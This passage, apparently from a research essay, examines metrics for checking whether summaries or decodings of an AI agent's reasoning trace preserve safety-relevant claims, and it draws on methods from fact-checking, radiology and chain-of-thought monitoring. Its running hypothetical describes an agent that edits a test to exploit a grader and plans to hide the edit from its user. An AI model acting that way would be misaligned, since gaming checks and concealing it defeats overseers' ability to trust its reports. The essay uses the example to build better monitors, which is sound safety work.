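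Wanner and colleagues measured this effect on biographies of 500 people written by 12 language models. They ran several splitters on the same texts and counted the subclaims that the original sentences supported. Depending on the splitter, the average per biography ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, and the FActScores varied too. Two splitters with different instructions but the same worked examples both produced about 32 supported subclaims, so the examples seem to matter more than the instruction. A published recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without the splitter's full prompt, including its examples.

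Repetition distorts the totals further. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a sentence about the footballer Ronaldo playing for Corinthians and winning two trophies there. Their splitter attaches the club to each trophy, so one fact about the club counts twice unless the scorer merges duplicates. Merging slightly reduced the average error against human scores, from 0.085 to 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reasoning trace that repeats the same plan ten times would need merging much more. But the scorer should record where each repetition occurred, because a late one can show that the agent still held to its plan.

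Whether splitting makes a checker more accurate at all is disputed. Hu and colleagues express the trade-off as a difference:

gain = *A*(pieces) × (1 − *E*) − *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*)

*A* is the checker's accuracy on the pieces or on the whole claim, *E* is the error from splitting and repeated searches for evidence, and *e* is the error from a single search. If *E* is 0.15 and *e* is 0.05, splitting helps a weak checker whose accuracy rises from 60% on whole claims to 80% on pieces, because the product rises from 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 to 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. It hurts a strong checker whose accuracy rises only from 90% to 93%, because the product falls from 0.86 to 0.79.

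In their experiments on single claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitter raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a much stronger MiniCheck model from 80.0% to 71.1%. The original *MiniCheck* study had also found no consistent benefit from splitting, at two to four times the cost. In Liu and colleagues' tests on short claims with the evidence supplied, their main model scored an F1 of 86.2 without splitting and between 81.1 and 85.9 with three splitting methods.

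*CREDENCE* (2026) reports the opposite. With a small trained checker, splitting claims raised accuracy on all five of its benchmarks, from 0.2 points on claims that were already simple to 25.8 points on complex scientific ones. These results fit Hu and colleagues' formula better than they first appear to, because it predicts gains for compound claims and weaker checkers. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each subclaim had its own matching evidence and a reliable label, but could otherwise be useless or harmful.

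A scorer that has both traces avoids some of this noise because it doesn't need to search the web. It also has a different aim, since an overseer wants to know which statement changed, whereas a fact-checker splits a claim to reach one answer about it. So it makes sense to split a long trace into propositions about as large as P1 to P6, and to split further only if a proposition contains two things that could change the verdict separately. Hu and colleagues similarly found that the checker did best when there were no more subclaims than sentences.

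The score also depends on how the scorer combines the labels. *CREDENCE* describes a majority vote and a stricter rule that counts the whole claim as refuted if any subclaim is refuted. Every recovery in the running example would pass a majority vote, since at most one claim in each counts against it.

### Comparing the fields of a claim

An "altered" label does not show what changed, so the scorer can compare the fields from the earlier list, such as actor, action, object, intent and negation. P4 and its partner in the wrong-actor recovery differ only in the actor, and P6 and its partner in the flipped-intent recovery differ only in negation.

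*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) introduces QASemConsistency, which splits a sentence into short question-and-answer pairs. It draws on a tradition in semantics that treats a sentence as describing an event with separate participants and circumstances. "Mary bought a book yesterday" becomes "Who bought something? Mary", "What did someone buy? A book" and "When did someone buy something? Yesterday". Annotators then decide whether the reference text supports each pair.

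One example is a news summary about "a man who died of measles". According to the article, the man had measles but the cause of death was unclear. FActScore's splitter produces the claim "The man died of measles", which is unsupported as a whole. The question-based method checks who died (supported) separately from how (not supported). The whole summary scores 7/12 with this method and 1/5 with FActScore's claims, so the score again depends on how finely the summary is split.

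In the 3,098 question–answer pairs that Cattan and colleagues collected, 27% of the verbs and other event words had both supported and unsupported pairs. Annotators also agreed more than in Pagnoni and colleagues' study of whole sentences, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.79 against 0.58. The texts differed, so the comparison is rough, but annotators seem to agree more easily on a narrow question. Models did less well, and the best of those tested, GPT-4o, had a balanced accuracy of 76% to 82%. The question format helped a smaller model, which lost 3 to 6 points when the researchers turned the pairs back into plain statements.

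However, separate questions can miss details swapped between claims. Suppose that in the reference the user edited the rounding code and the agent edited the test, and the recovery swaps the two. The reference still supports both answers to "Who edited something?" (the user and the agent) and both answers to "What did someone edit?" (the rounding code and the test), so every question-answer pair passes if read literally. To catch the swap, the scorer has to compare the fields within one pair of claims, such as the agent's edit in the recovery and the agent's edit in the reference.

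Liu and colleagues keep the parts together in a different way. *TriQua* stores a simple claim as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, and attaches time, place, cause or condition as *qualifiers*. For example, the French population figure is a triple, and "2026" and "excluding overseas departments" are qualifiers. The checker receives the whole structure and marks the parts that are wrong. The conditional version of P6 would be the triple (agent, will not mention, edit), with the user's earlier approval attached as a condition. A recovery that omitted the condition would visibly lack that qualifier.

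*The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns against forcing every claim into a fixed set of slots, such as who, what and when, because doing so broke short claims into pieces too vague to check. To repair this, the paper scores each piece again with the full claim as context. It also found that splitting a claim into only as many facts as it contains avoided the largest losses. In a record with nine fields, most entries for a short sentence should therefore read "not stated", and the scorer should not treat those entries as separate claims.

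Comparing fields helps diagnose what went wrong in a claim, but a claim should count as conveyed only if all its fields agree. If the scorer added up fields instead of claims, the example with the flipped intent would get 53 of 54 fields right and score 0.98, about as high as its score from counting shared words. *TriQua* deliberately gives this kind of partial credit, on the grounds that rejecting a claim for one wrong year is unfair. But the error that matters for a safety verdict can lie in a single field.

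### Order and cause

Matching claim by claim ignores the order of the claims. Suppose the reference trace ends with P6 followed by a change of mind, "Actually, I will mention it". A recovery that swaps the two sentences contains the same claims, so its precision and recall are perfect, but its reader flags an agent that had decided to be open.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces *MontageLie*, a benchmark built around this gap. It contains 1,303 long stories and television transcripts with their summaries. A model broke each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary in the shuffled order, producing a misleading account made of true statements. In one example, a man is violent before a breakup, but the reordered summary makes his violence look like a reaction to the woman going out with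 someone else. People checked 200 reordered summaries and found that nearly all changed the meaning while keeping the events intact.

The table gives AUC scores for telling correct summaries from reordered ones, where 50 again means guessing.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.5 |
| SummaC, trained version | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, rating the whole summary | 64.2 |
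| DoveScore | 65.3 |

GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a current one would probably do better at rating the whole summary. But a better model would not fix FActScore, which discards the order before the checker sees the claims.

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own repair. It separates events from descriptions, checks both, and multiplies the events' score by an order score: 1 minus the share of event pairs that appear in the wrong order. With *α* as the share of claims that are events,

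DoveScore = *α* × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − *α*) × (share of descriptions supported)

This still treats all pairs alike. In the change-of-mind example, the trace has seven statements, which make 21 pairs, and one pair is reversed. Even if all seven statements count as events, the score is 20/21, or 0.95.

A more direct fix is to record the links between claims as claims too. The scorer adds "The agent decided to mention the edit after deciding not to" to the reference list, and the swapped recovery contradicts it. Causal links can be handled the same way. P5 should become "The agent decided to edit the test because the grader only checks whether tests pass", not a free-standing fact about the grader. Otherwise a recovery that mentions the grader's limits but gives an innocent reason for the edit would convey most of P5. Recording every possible link would make the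 list too long, so the scorer needs to keep only the links that the trace states outright and those that the verdict depends on.

### A composite of entity, relation and quantity errors

Field comparison sorts errors one claim at a time, while the Composite Hallucination Index, from *CHI* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, September 2026), sorts them for a whole summary. The index has three parts, which cover named entities, relations (subject–verb–object triples) and quantities. Each part compares the source, a human reference summary and the generated summary, and has factors for content that the generated summary preserves, invents or omits. The index is the harmonic mean of the three parts, so one low value lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average.

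Matching claim by claim counts omissions, which support checks miss. In one example, MiniCheck gives a perfect score to a summary of a bank's results that leaves out $1.5 billion set aside for bad loans.

Katwe and colleagues tested the index on 100 news articles, each summarized by 16 systems, with human ratings for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. CHI's ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.66 with their ranking by average human rating, the highest of the metrics compared. But that average includes fluency and relevance. When the systems were ranked by consistency, the rating closest to recovery fidelity, CHI's correlation was 0.25, and its relation part alone had a correlation of 0.51. On individual summaries, CHI's correlation with consistency was only 0.08, compared with 0.38 for MiniCheck. An index like this might help a developer choose a summarizer, but it gives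 almost no information about whether a particular trace is safe to rely on.

The case studies report values as high as 0.95, which the formulas as printed cannot produce. Each part divides the sum of the exponentials of two desirable factors by the sum of the exponentials of all five or six factors. Since the desirable factors cannot exceed 1 and the others cannot fall below 0, no part can exceed about 0.64. If the source, reference and summary contain exactly the same entities, the entity part is 0.50.

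In the running example, the relation category should catch the wrong actor, but CHI could easily miss the flipped intent, a missing "not" that changes no entity or quantity. CHI treats two relations as equal if their embeddings are similar enough, with a cutoff of 0.85, and edits that changed the meaning scored at about that level or higher in Frias's audit. Katwe and colleagues also report trouble with long chains of pronouns and with causes that run through several steps.

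### The FINAL benchmark

A scorer could also skip the pipeline and ask a model to list the errors in its own words. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, September 2025) introduced the FINAL benchmark to test this. The benchmark has 1,405 pairs of a source text and a summary, with 2,131 errors described in plain sentences, such as "The summary refers to Amazon, but the text says it was Philips being investigated."

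The researchers based the descriptions on an older dataset with human explanations of errors. They rewrote the explanations so that each covered one error, then had a model propose errors that the original annotators had missed and checked the proposals by hand. This raised the number of errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the older dataset had labeled as correct, 128 contained errors, so human labels for this task can be quite incomplete.

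GPT-4o scores a model by matching the errors the model lists to those in the benchmark's list, which is claim matching applied to error descriptions. Compared with human matches, GPT-4o's had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92.

| Approach | Average F1 over four models |
|---|---|
| List the errors directly, no examples | 0.46 |
| List the errors directly, with examples | 0.54 |
| Split into atomic facts, then check each | 0.55 |
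| Reason step by step, then list the errors | 0.60 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best individual result, 0.67, with step-by-step reasoning. All four models date from 2024, so the absolute scores are out of date. Models raised fewer false alarms but missed many more inconsistent summaries when asked only whether a summary was consistent than when asked for every error.

The errors that models most often missed were additions that were true but absent from the source. One summary correctly named the asteroid on which a Japanese spacecraft had landed, although the article did not name it. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88% of the false ones, so it had apparently been checking the summaries partly against its own knowledge. Fang and Marks's decoding gave Sally Ride's correct year of birth, although the original reasoning never mentioned it. A model that checks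 claims against its own knowledge would miss that addition too. In a recovered trace, the most dangerous additions would be plausible ones, such as a routine statement that the agent informed its user.

Models also often reported omissions as errors, although the instructions told them to check only what the summary contained. An overseer wants to know about omissions, but a judge that mixes them with inventions makes both precision and recall unreliable. Using a separate prompt for each direction of the comparison keeps the labels "missing" and "added" apart. Another frequent false alarm was flagging a statement that the source implied but did not state. Planting true additions and correct inferences can show how prone a particular judge is to each mistake.

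## Weighting errors by their effect on the verdict

Claim matching shows which claims a recovery lost or altered, but claim recall counts a lost detail about rounding as heavily as a lost plan to deceive the user. Weights correct this. Give each reference claim *i* a weight *wᵢ* for its effect on the safety verdict, and let *mᵢ* be 1 if the recovered trace conveys the claim and 0 if it does not. Then

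weighted recall = Σᵢ *wᵢmᵢ* / Σᵢ *wᵢ*

In the running example, only P4 (the agent edits the test) and P6 (it will not mention the edit) determine the verdict, so each gets a weight of 1 and the other four propositions get 0.

| Recovered trace | Claim recall | Weighted recall | Correct verdict preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actor | 5/6 | 1/2 | No |
| Flipped intent | 5/6 | 1/2 | No |
| Missing step | 5/6 | 1/2 | No |
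| Harmless omission | 5/6 | 1 | Yes |
| Correct paraphrase | 6/6 | 1 | Yes |
| False reassurance | 6/6 | 1 | No |

Weighted recall now separates the harmless omission from the three recoveries that lose or alter a decisive claim. It still gives a perfect score to the false reassurance, which keeps all six propositions and adds that the agent told the user about the edit. Precision therefore needs weights too. A recovered claim gets a weight of 1 if it would help to establish or cancel a condition of the verdict. The false reassurance contains three such claims, and the reference supports two of them, so the weighted precision is 2/3.

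### One fatal error among many decisive claims

With only two decisive claims, losing one halves the score. In a longer trace, losing one can change the verdict but barely lower the average. Suppose an agent edits 19 tests, describes each edit separately, and writes once that it won't mention any of them. The verdict is "flag" if the agent edits at least one test and intends to hide it. All 20 statements are decisive by the earlier definition, because the verdict changes if a recovery loses either the statement about concealment or all 19 statements about edits.

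A reader clears the agent if the recovery drops only the sentence about concealment, even though its weighted recall is 19/20. A reader correctly flags the agent if the recovery keeps only that sentence and a single edit, even though it scores 2/20.

The *any-decisive-error rule* uses no average. It fails a recovery that loses or alters any decisive claim, or that adds an unsupported claim bearing on a condition of the verdict. This catches the recovery that scored 0.95, but it also fails the one that scored 0.10. If only the verdict matters, the scorer can apply the rule to the minimal decisive sets and fail a recovery for lost claims only when it conveys no member of some set. The two sets here are the sentence about concealment and the 19 edits, so a recovery that conveys that sentence and at least one edit passes. The stricter version still makes sense if someone has to undo every edit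 afterwards.

The strict rule is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of conveyed claims as lost, with each error independent. A perfect recovery of a trace with 20 decisive claims would then pass with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so failures are worth checking a second time before they are counted. Real losses add up in the same way. If a decoder conveys 98% of decisive claims, about a third of 20-claim traces would lose at least one. Reports should therefore give both the average over claims and the share of traces that fail.

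### Radiology reports and CRIMSON

Radiology has the most developed methods for this kind of scoring. Evaluators there also compare a generated text with a reference, and the errors they find range from harmless, such as missing age-related wear in the spine, to potentially fatal, such as missing a collapsed lung.

Early metrics did not make this distinction. RadGraph, from 2021, extracts medical entities and the relations between them from both reports and compares the two sets. GREEN, from 2024, has a language model list errors in six categories and separates clinically significant errors from insignificant ones, with nothing in between. In March 2026, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, introduced a metric for chest X-ray reports with four levels of severity:

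| Severity of the finding | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax, a life-threatening form of collapsed lung |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | A moderate amount of fluid around the lung |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | An extra rib at the neck |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Degenerative changes in the spine |

How much weight an error should get depends on the case. Calcium in the aorta is expected in a 75-year-old patient but may warrant action in a 25-year-old. Similarly, losing P2 is harmless for one safety question but misleading for another.

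CRIMSON recognizes *false findings*, which only the generated report contains, *missing findings*, which only the reference contains, and *attribute errors* in findings that appear in both. Attribute errors concern location, severity, shape, measurements, certainty, change over time, and reading too much or too little into a finding. The score follows in three steps:

1. Each matched finding with weight *w* earns a credit of *w* × *w*/(*w* + *E*), where *E* is 0.5 for every significant attribute error and 0 for negligible ones. Let *C* be the total credit.
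2. Subtract *F*, the total weight of the false findings.
3. Divide by *W*, the total weight of the reference findings, to get (*C* − *F*)/*W*.

If *F* exceeds *C*, the score is −*A*/(1 + *A*), where *A* = *F* − *C*, which keeps it above −1. If the reference contains nothing with a positive weight, a report without weighted false findings scores 1. For all other patients, a report that calls everything normal scores 0, so a negative score means a radiologist would probably do better to start from a template filled in with normal findings.

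Because the formula is a weighted average, a report can miss the most serious finding and still score well. Take a reference with one urgent finding and eight actionable ones, for a total weight of 5. A report that misses only the urgent finding scores 4/5, or 0.8. A report that puts an urgent finding on the wrong side of the body keeps 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, of the credit for that finding. Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit by arguing that even an inaccurate mention directs the radiologist's attention to the abnormality. That argument carries over poorly to reasoning traces, because an overseer who reads that the *user* decided to edit the test, when the agent did, has no reason to look more closely at the agent.

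Baharoon and colleagues tested the metric on reports for 50 patients in which six radiologists had counted the significant errors. Each patient had four other reports to compare with the reference, all taken from an existing collection. Each of the four was chosen to score well on a different metric, so the test ran on four sets. The table gives the range of Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

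| Measure | Agreement with radiologists' error counts (τ) |
|---|---|
| CRIMSON score | 0.61–0.71 |
| GREEN score | 0.62–0.70 |
| CRIMSON, number of errors | 0.72–0.74 |
| GREEN, number of errors | 0.71–0.80 |
| CRIMSON, errors weighted by severity | 0.77–0.80 |

Weighting raised the agreement of CRIMSON's error count with the radiologists on all four sets. But the finished score, which also gives credit for correct findings, agreed with them no better than GREEN's. This is partly because the radiologists had produced counts, which favors metrics that are also counts. With 50 patients, the smaller differences may also be due to chance. In a separate test, CRIMSON ranked reports correctly in all 30 cases, while no earlier metric did so in more than 10. Baharoon and colleagues designed those cases around the principles they had built into the metric, so the result mainly shows that it works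 as intended.

### Counting errors instead of averaging them

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) extracts findings from each report separately, matches them, and grades the differences. It then reports the number of significant errors instead of an average, so correct findings cannot offset them. It counts errors on the reference side, such as omitted findings, separately from errors on the generated side, such as invented ones.

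Two of its design choices are useful for recovered traces. One concerns normal findings, which CRIMSON ignores because radiologists differ in how many they write down. Corbière and colleagues point out that a normal finding can be the answer to the clinical question, such as "no pulmonary embolism" for a patient with a suspected clot in the lung. Reasoning traces contain the same kind of statement, such as an agent's rejection of a plan to cheat.

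The other choice is how to weight altered findings. If a report turns "moderate pulmonary edema" into "no pulmonary edema", RadMatch grades the error by the more serious of the two statements. A scorer who takes weights only from the reference could miss an error that starts from a harmless claim. For example, P1, that the user asked the agent to make the payment tests pass, has a weight of 0. A recovery might change it to "The user asked the agent to edit the test and leave the edit out of the report". The agent would then have nothing to hide from its user, and a reader would clear the agent even though P4 and P6 are intact. Using the higher weight of the two versions catches this error.

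Deciding which errors are significant is the hardest part. Corbière and colleagues had two radiologists independently compare each of 300 CT reports with its reference. The radiologists' agreement was 0.69 on the number of errors per report but only 0.40 on the number of significant errors. RadMatch's agreement with the radiologists on significant errors was 0.45, compared with 0.35 for CRIMSON. In a further check of 60 cases, radiologists confirmed 98.5% of RadMatch's matches but kept only 75 of the 100 errors it had classified as significant, and they downgraded most of the others to insignificant.

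Using a stronger judge did not remove the difficulty. Seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored between 0.40 and 0.48 on significant errors. The elaborate procedure also did little to improve agreement, since asking the same judge for the number of significant errors in a single call gave 0.42. The procedure's advantage is that it records every counted error, so a person can look each one up and dispute it.

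Deciding which errors matter should be easier for safety traces than for medical reports in one respect. Whether an error would change a patient's treatment depends partly on professional judgment, but a scorer who has written the verdict as a rule, such as "E and H", can often work out whether an error changes it. Any disagreement is then about the rule itself, for instance how firm an intention must be before it counts.

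The references also differ. A radiologist's report describes the patient, so it may contain things that the images given to a model do not show. In *Beyond Report Imitation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist judged that the stored images did not support 25.2% of the checkable points in a sample of ultrasound reports. Recovery fidelity avoids this problem because the recovery is supposed to convey the reference trace itself. The problem returns if someone treats the trace as a record of what went on inside the model.

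### Catching serious errors and tolerating harmless ones

A judge can catch every serious error by objecting to everything, so *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics separately on catching serious errors and on accepting harmless variation. It used 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports, half with a clinically significant error and half with only harmless variation, such as a synonym or a negligible difference in a measurement. Language models marked each discrepancy as critical, significant or insignificant, and a single critical or significant mark was enough to fail the report, which is the any-decisive-error rule applied to medical reports.

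| Metric or model | Significant errors caught | Harmless variation accepted |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |

BLEU did far worse than a coin flip, which would get about 50% on both. It must usually have scored harmless variation lower than real errors, as happened with paraphrases and reversals in the running example. The figures for BLEU, GREEN and CRIMSON are somewhat inflated because Lu and colleagues chose each cutoff on the same 400 pairs.

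GPT-5.1 would look nearly perfect in a test with only serious errors, yet it rejected more than half of the harmless variations. Lu and colleagues found this bias toward severity in nearly all the language models they tried. The any-error rule makes its effect worse, because one overly severe mark fails a whole report.

They also tried splitting the task, so that a model first listed the discrepancies and then judged each one in a separate call. GPT-5.1 accepted more harmless variation this way (69.5%) and lost little sensitivity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted less, dropping from 84.0% to 51.0%. Newer models may be better calibrated, but these opposite results are a good reason to measure both sensitivity and acceptance of harmless variation again whenever the judge or the prompt changes.

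### Severity in clinical notes

AI-written clinical notes are closer to recovered traces than radiology reports are, because their source is also a text, the transcript of a consultation. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 notes sentence by sentence. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

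| Error | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 1.47% of note sentences | 84 of 191 (44%) |
| Omission | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 286 of 1,712 (16.7%) |

A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they made up over three quarters of all major errors. A scorer who checked only what the notes said would therefore have missed most of the major errors. Counting by severity also changed which prompt looked better. One revision slightly increased hallucinations, mostly minor ones, while reducing both major and minor omissions.

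Omissions were also the most common error in a smaller study. The trade publication TechTarget reports that physicians in a Stanford pilot found omissions in 25% of 100 AI-written discharge summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and rated 88% of the summaries as having no potential for harm. Hallucinations can also outnumber omissions. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, used Asgari and colleagues' definition and reported 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major, and one major omission.

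Average harm is a poor guide to the worst case. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* rated potential harm from 0 to 7 in summaries of 100 hospital stays. The model's summaries averaged 0.84 and the physicians' 0.36, both very low, but one of the model's summaries scored 4 or more. A serious error can also be a single wrong word. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, an AI summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate", which could have led to the wrong treatment.

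Error rates from different studies are hard to compare. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), reported hallucination rates in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, and a review of 30 studies found only one that had analyzed risks to patient safety. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the counting method can contribute to such a spread. The study ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which are tools that draft clinical notes. One language model proposed possible errors and dropped the least important. The same model and one from another developer then tried to refute the rest. By this standard, 31.3% of the 565 notes contained at least one error, and 476 of the 617 errors that received a severity grade were critical. The share of critical errors is high partly because earlier filtering had removed less important candidates.

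Fox and colleagues then rechecked a sample of the candidate errors with the same model, evidence and settings but different instructions. Under a strict instruction to reject any candidate it could defensibly refute, the model confirmed 9.3% of them. Under a lenient instruction, it confirmed 79.0%. Depending on the instruction, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes counted as containing an error. A false-clear rate for recovered traces would also depend on the judge's instructions, so it would be hard to interpret unless those instructions were reported.

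Severity grades need written instructions as well. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two leading models graded the importance of the same details without a rubric and agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66. The two runs used different pairs of models and different details, so the rubric may not account for the whole improvement.

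The same paper tested how well model judges notice omissions. When the judges assessed a whole note, they could hardly tell a note with a missing fact from the complete version. Listing the facts first and checking each one separately helped, but the better of two such methods still detected only 36.9% of notes with an omission. A scorer should therefore ask about each decisive claim by name instead of asking whether "anything important" is missing.

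### Comparing verdicts

Weights and severity grades only predict whether an error changes the verdict. *Verdict agreement* tests it directly:

1. Fix one safety question and one prompt.
2. Give the judge the reference trace and record its verdict.
3. In a separate session, give the same judge the recovered trace and record its verdict.
4. Give it the reference trace again, to see how often it disagrees with itself.
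5. Count false clears and false alarms separately.

Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 reference traces and gives the following verdicts on the recoveries (the numbers are invented):

| | Recovery flagged | Recovery cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Reference flagged | 30 | 20 |
| Reference cleared | 10 | 940 |

The verdicts agree in 97% of cases, but the recoveries fail to show the reason to flag in 20 of the 50 cases that had one, a false-clear rate of 40%. The false-alarm rate is 10 out of 950, or 1.1%. A summarizer that always wrote "The agent worked on the payment tests" would reach 95% agreement with a false-clear rate of 100%.

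A baseline that gives the same answer for every case is worth running. Corbière and colleagues compared report-writing models with a fixed template that calls every patient normal. In 38 of 41 tests on CT scans, the models made significantly more serious errors than the template because they added more false findings than correct ones.

Research on monitoring chains of thought uses a measure, g-mean², that exposes the useless summarizer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses it in its charts and defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the measure in its simplest form, which is the product that Yan and colleagues used: *sensitivity* (the share of positive cases flagged) times *specificity* (the share of negative cases cleared). If the verdicts on the reference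 traces are taken as correct, the invented recoveries score 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.59, and the useless summarizer scores 0.

OpenAI does not take its correct answers from a monitor's verdict on the trace. Its 13 evaluations obtain them in three other ways:

- **Intervention evaluations** change something in the agent's environment, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the behavior.
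- **Process evaluations** use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and test whether a monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property evaluations** test whether a monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the agent exploited its grader.

Scoring a monitor on interventions requires a correction, because a model might have given the hinted answer without the hint. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains the calculation. If a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 15% without it, the hint's effect is 45 percentage points. At least 45/60, or 75%, of the hinted answers given with the hint are due to it, and a useful monitor should flag at least that share. The paper calculates specificity separately for responses with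 and without the hint and takes the geometric mean of the two, so a monitor cannot score well just by flagging nothing when there was no hint.

These methods suit recovered traces because the experimenter knows the correct answer independently of the judge. If a monitor misses an exploit in both the reference and the recovery, the problem is in the trace or the monitor. If it misses the exploit only in the recovery, the recovery probably lost the evidence.

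### Where verdict agreement misleads

A judge can reach the right verdict from wrong claims. Suppose a recovery contains the claim that the agent decided to edit the *login* test and will not mention the edit, when the agent actually chose a different test. The judge correctly flags the agent, but an investigator will open the wrong file. Fang and Marks's decoding that named Condoleezza Rice also ended with the right answer. A scorer should keep claim-level labels alongside the verdicts because the labels reveal such errors.

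Agreement is also meaningless if the judge would have decided the same way without any trace. An overseer often sees the agent's actions too. If the log shows an edited test that the agent didn't report, a judge may flag the agent whatever the summary contains, and even a blank summary would then get perfect agreement. The scorer therefore needs a third condition in which the judge sees everything except the trace.

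OpenAI's evaluations include a comparison of this kind. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. A scorer could add the recovered trace as another condition and calculate how much of the benefit survives:

share of benefit kept = (*g*ᵣₑ꜀ − *g*ₙₒₙₑ) / (*g*ᵣₑf − *g*ₙₒₙₑ)

Here *g* is the monitor's g-mean², measured with the recovered trace, with no trace and with the reference trace. If the three values were 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, the recovered trace would keep half of the reference trace's benefit. The measure is only useful when the reference trace clearly helps, since otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

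Repetition in the test traces can make a poor recovery method look good. If an agent states ten times that it plans to cheat, a summarizer can drop nine of the statements without changing the verdict. The same summarizer may miss the plan when an agent states it only once, so the test set should include traces in which a single sentence decides the verdict.

Agreement on one safety question is weak evidence of agreement on another. OpenAI warns that each of its evaluations covers a single aspect of the reasoning. It found its models very monitorable in general, but monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether reasoning about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is visible to a monitor. An evaluator who cares about several kinds of misbehavior needs to ask a separate question about each and report the false clears and false alarms for each question.

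## Testing a metric with planted errors

A weighted score or a verdict comparison works only if the metric or judge behind it detects the errors that matter. Published accuracy figures are a weak guide because most come from news summaries, translations and medical reports. A scorer can test a metric directly on reasoning traces by planting errors in them. Since the scorer chose each error, they know what is wrong with the altered trace.

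### Building the test

A planted-error test starts with a reference trace that has a clear safety verdict and uses two altered versions of it. One rewords the trace harmlessly, and the other contains a small edit that changes the verdict. The metric scores both against the reference. The reference and its edited copy are a *minimal pair*, and the rewording is the control. If the control doesn't score higher, the metric gives more weight to wording than to the error.

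Counting shared words fails this test on P6, "I will not mention the edit in my report":

| Recovered version of P6 | Word-overlap F1 | Meaning preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| "My report will leave the edit out" | 0.63 | Yes |
| "I will mention the edit in my report" | 0.94 | No |
| "My report will include the edit" | 0.67 | No |

The first reversal copies nearly all of the original words, so its high score is expected. The second reversal is worded as freely as the correct version and shares the same five words with P6, but it scores higher than the correct version because it is one word shorter.

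The control should also match the kind of edit. If the edits delete sentences and the controls only reword them, a metric can pass by penalizing every deletion. For the question about a hidden edit, suitable pairs would be:

| Error type | Verdict-changing edit | Matching control |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actor | "The user decided to edit the test instead" | "The agent chose to change the test instead" |
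| Flipped intent | "I will mention the edit in my report" | "My report will leave the edit out" |
| Missing step | Delete P6 | Delete P2 |
| False reassurance | Add "In the end, the agent told the user about the edit" | Add "The agent will write a report" |
| Wrong order | Move a change of mind to before the plan it cancels | Swap P1 and P2 |

The sentence added in the fourth control is harmless because P6 already implies it. A lineup of true and false accounts can serve a similar purpose for activation descriptions, which have no reference.

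Each error type needs many cases, because a metric that catches all 50 planted reversals in a test could still have a true miss rate of almost 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The cases also need to cover traces of different lengths and errors at different positions, since some judges deduct less for a late error.

### What to report for each error type

- *Ranking accuracy* is the share of cases in which the control scores higher than the edited version. Ties count as failures.
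- *Detection rate* is the share of edited versions that score below the cutoff for an acceptable recovery.
- *False-alarm rate* is the share of controls that score below the same cutoff. These false alarms are the metric's mistakes, not invented reasons to flag an agent.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step, and used a model to replace one middle step in each with a plausible but illogical one. Judges saw the step and everything before it. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of the bad steps and o4-mini caught 92.0%, but DeepSeek-V3.1 also rejected 29.6% of the original steps, compared with 10.4% for o4-mini. When the judges were asked to locate the error in a whole solution, they reported an error in 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions.

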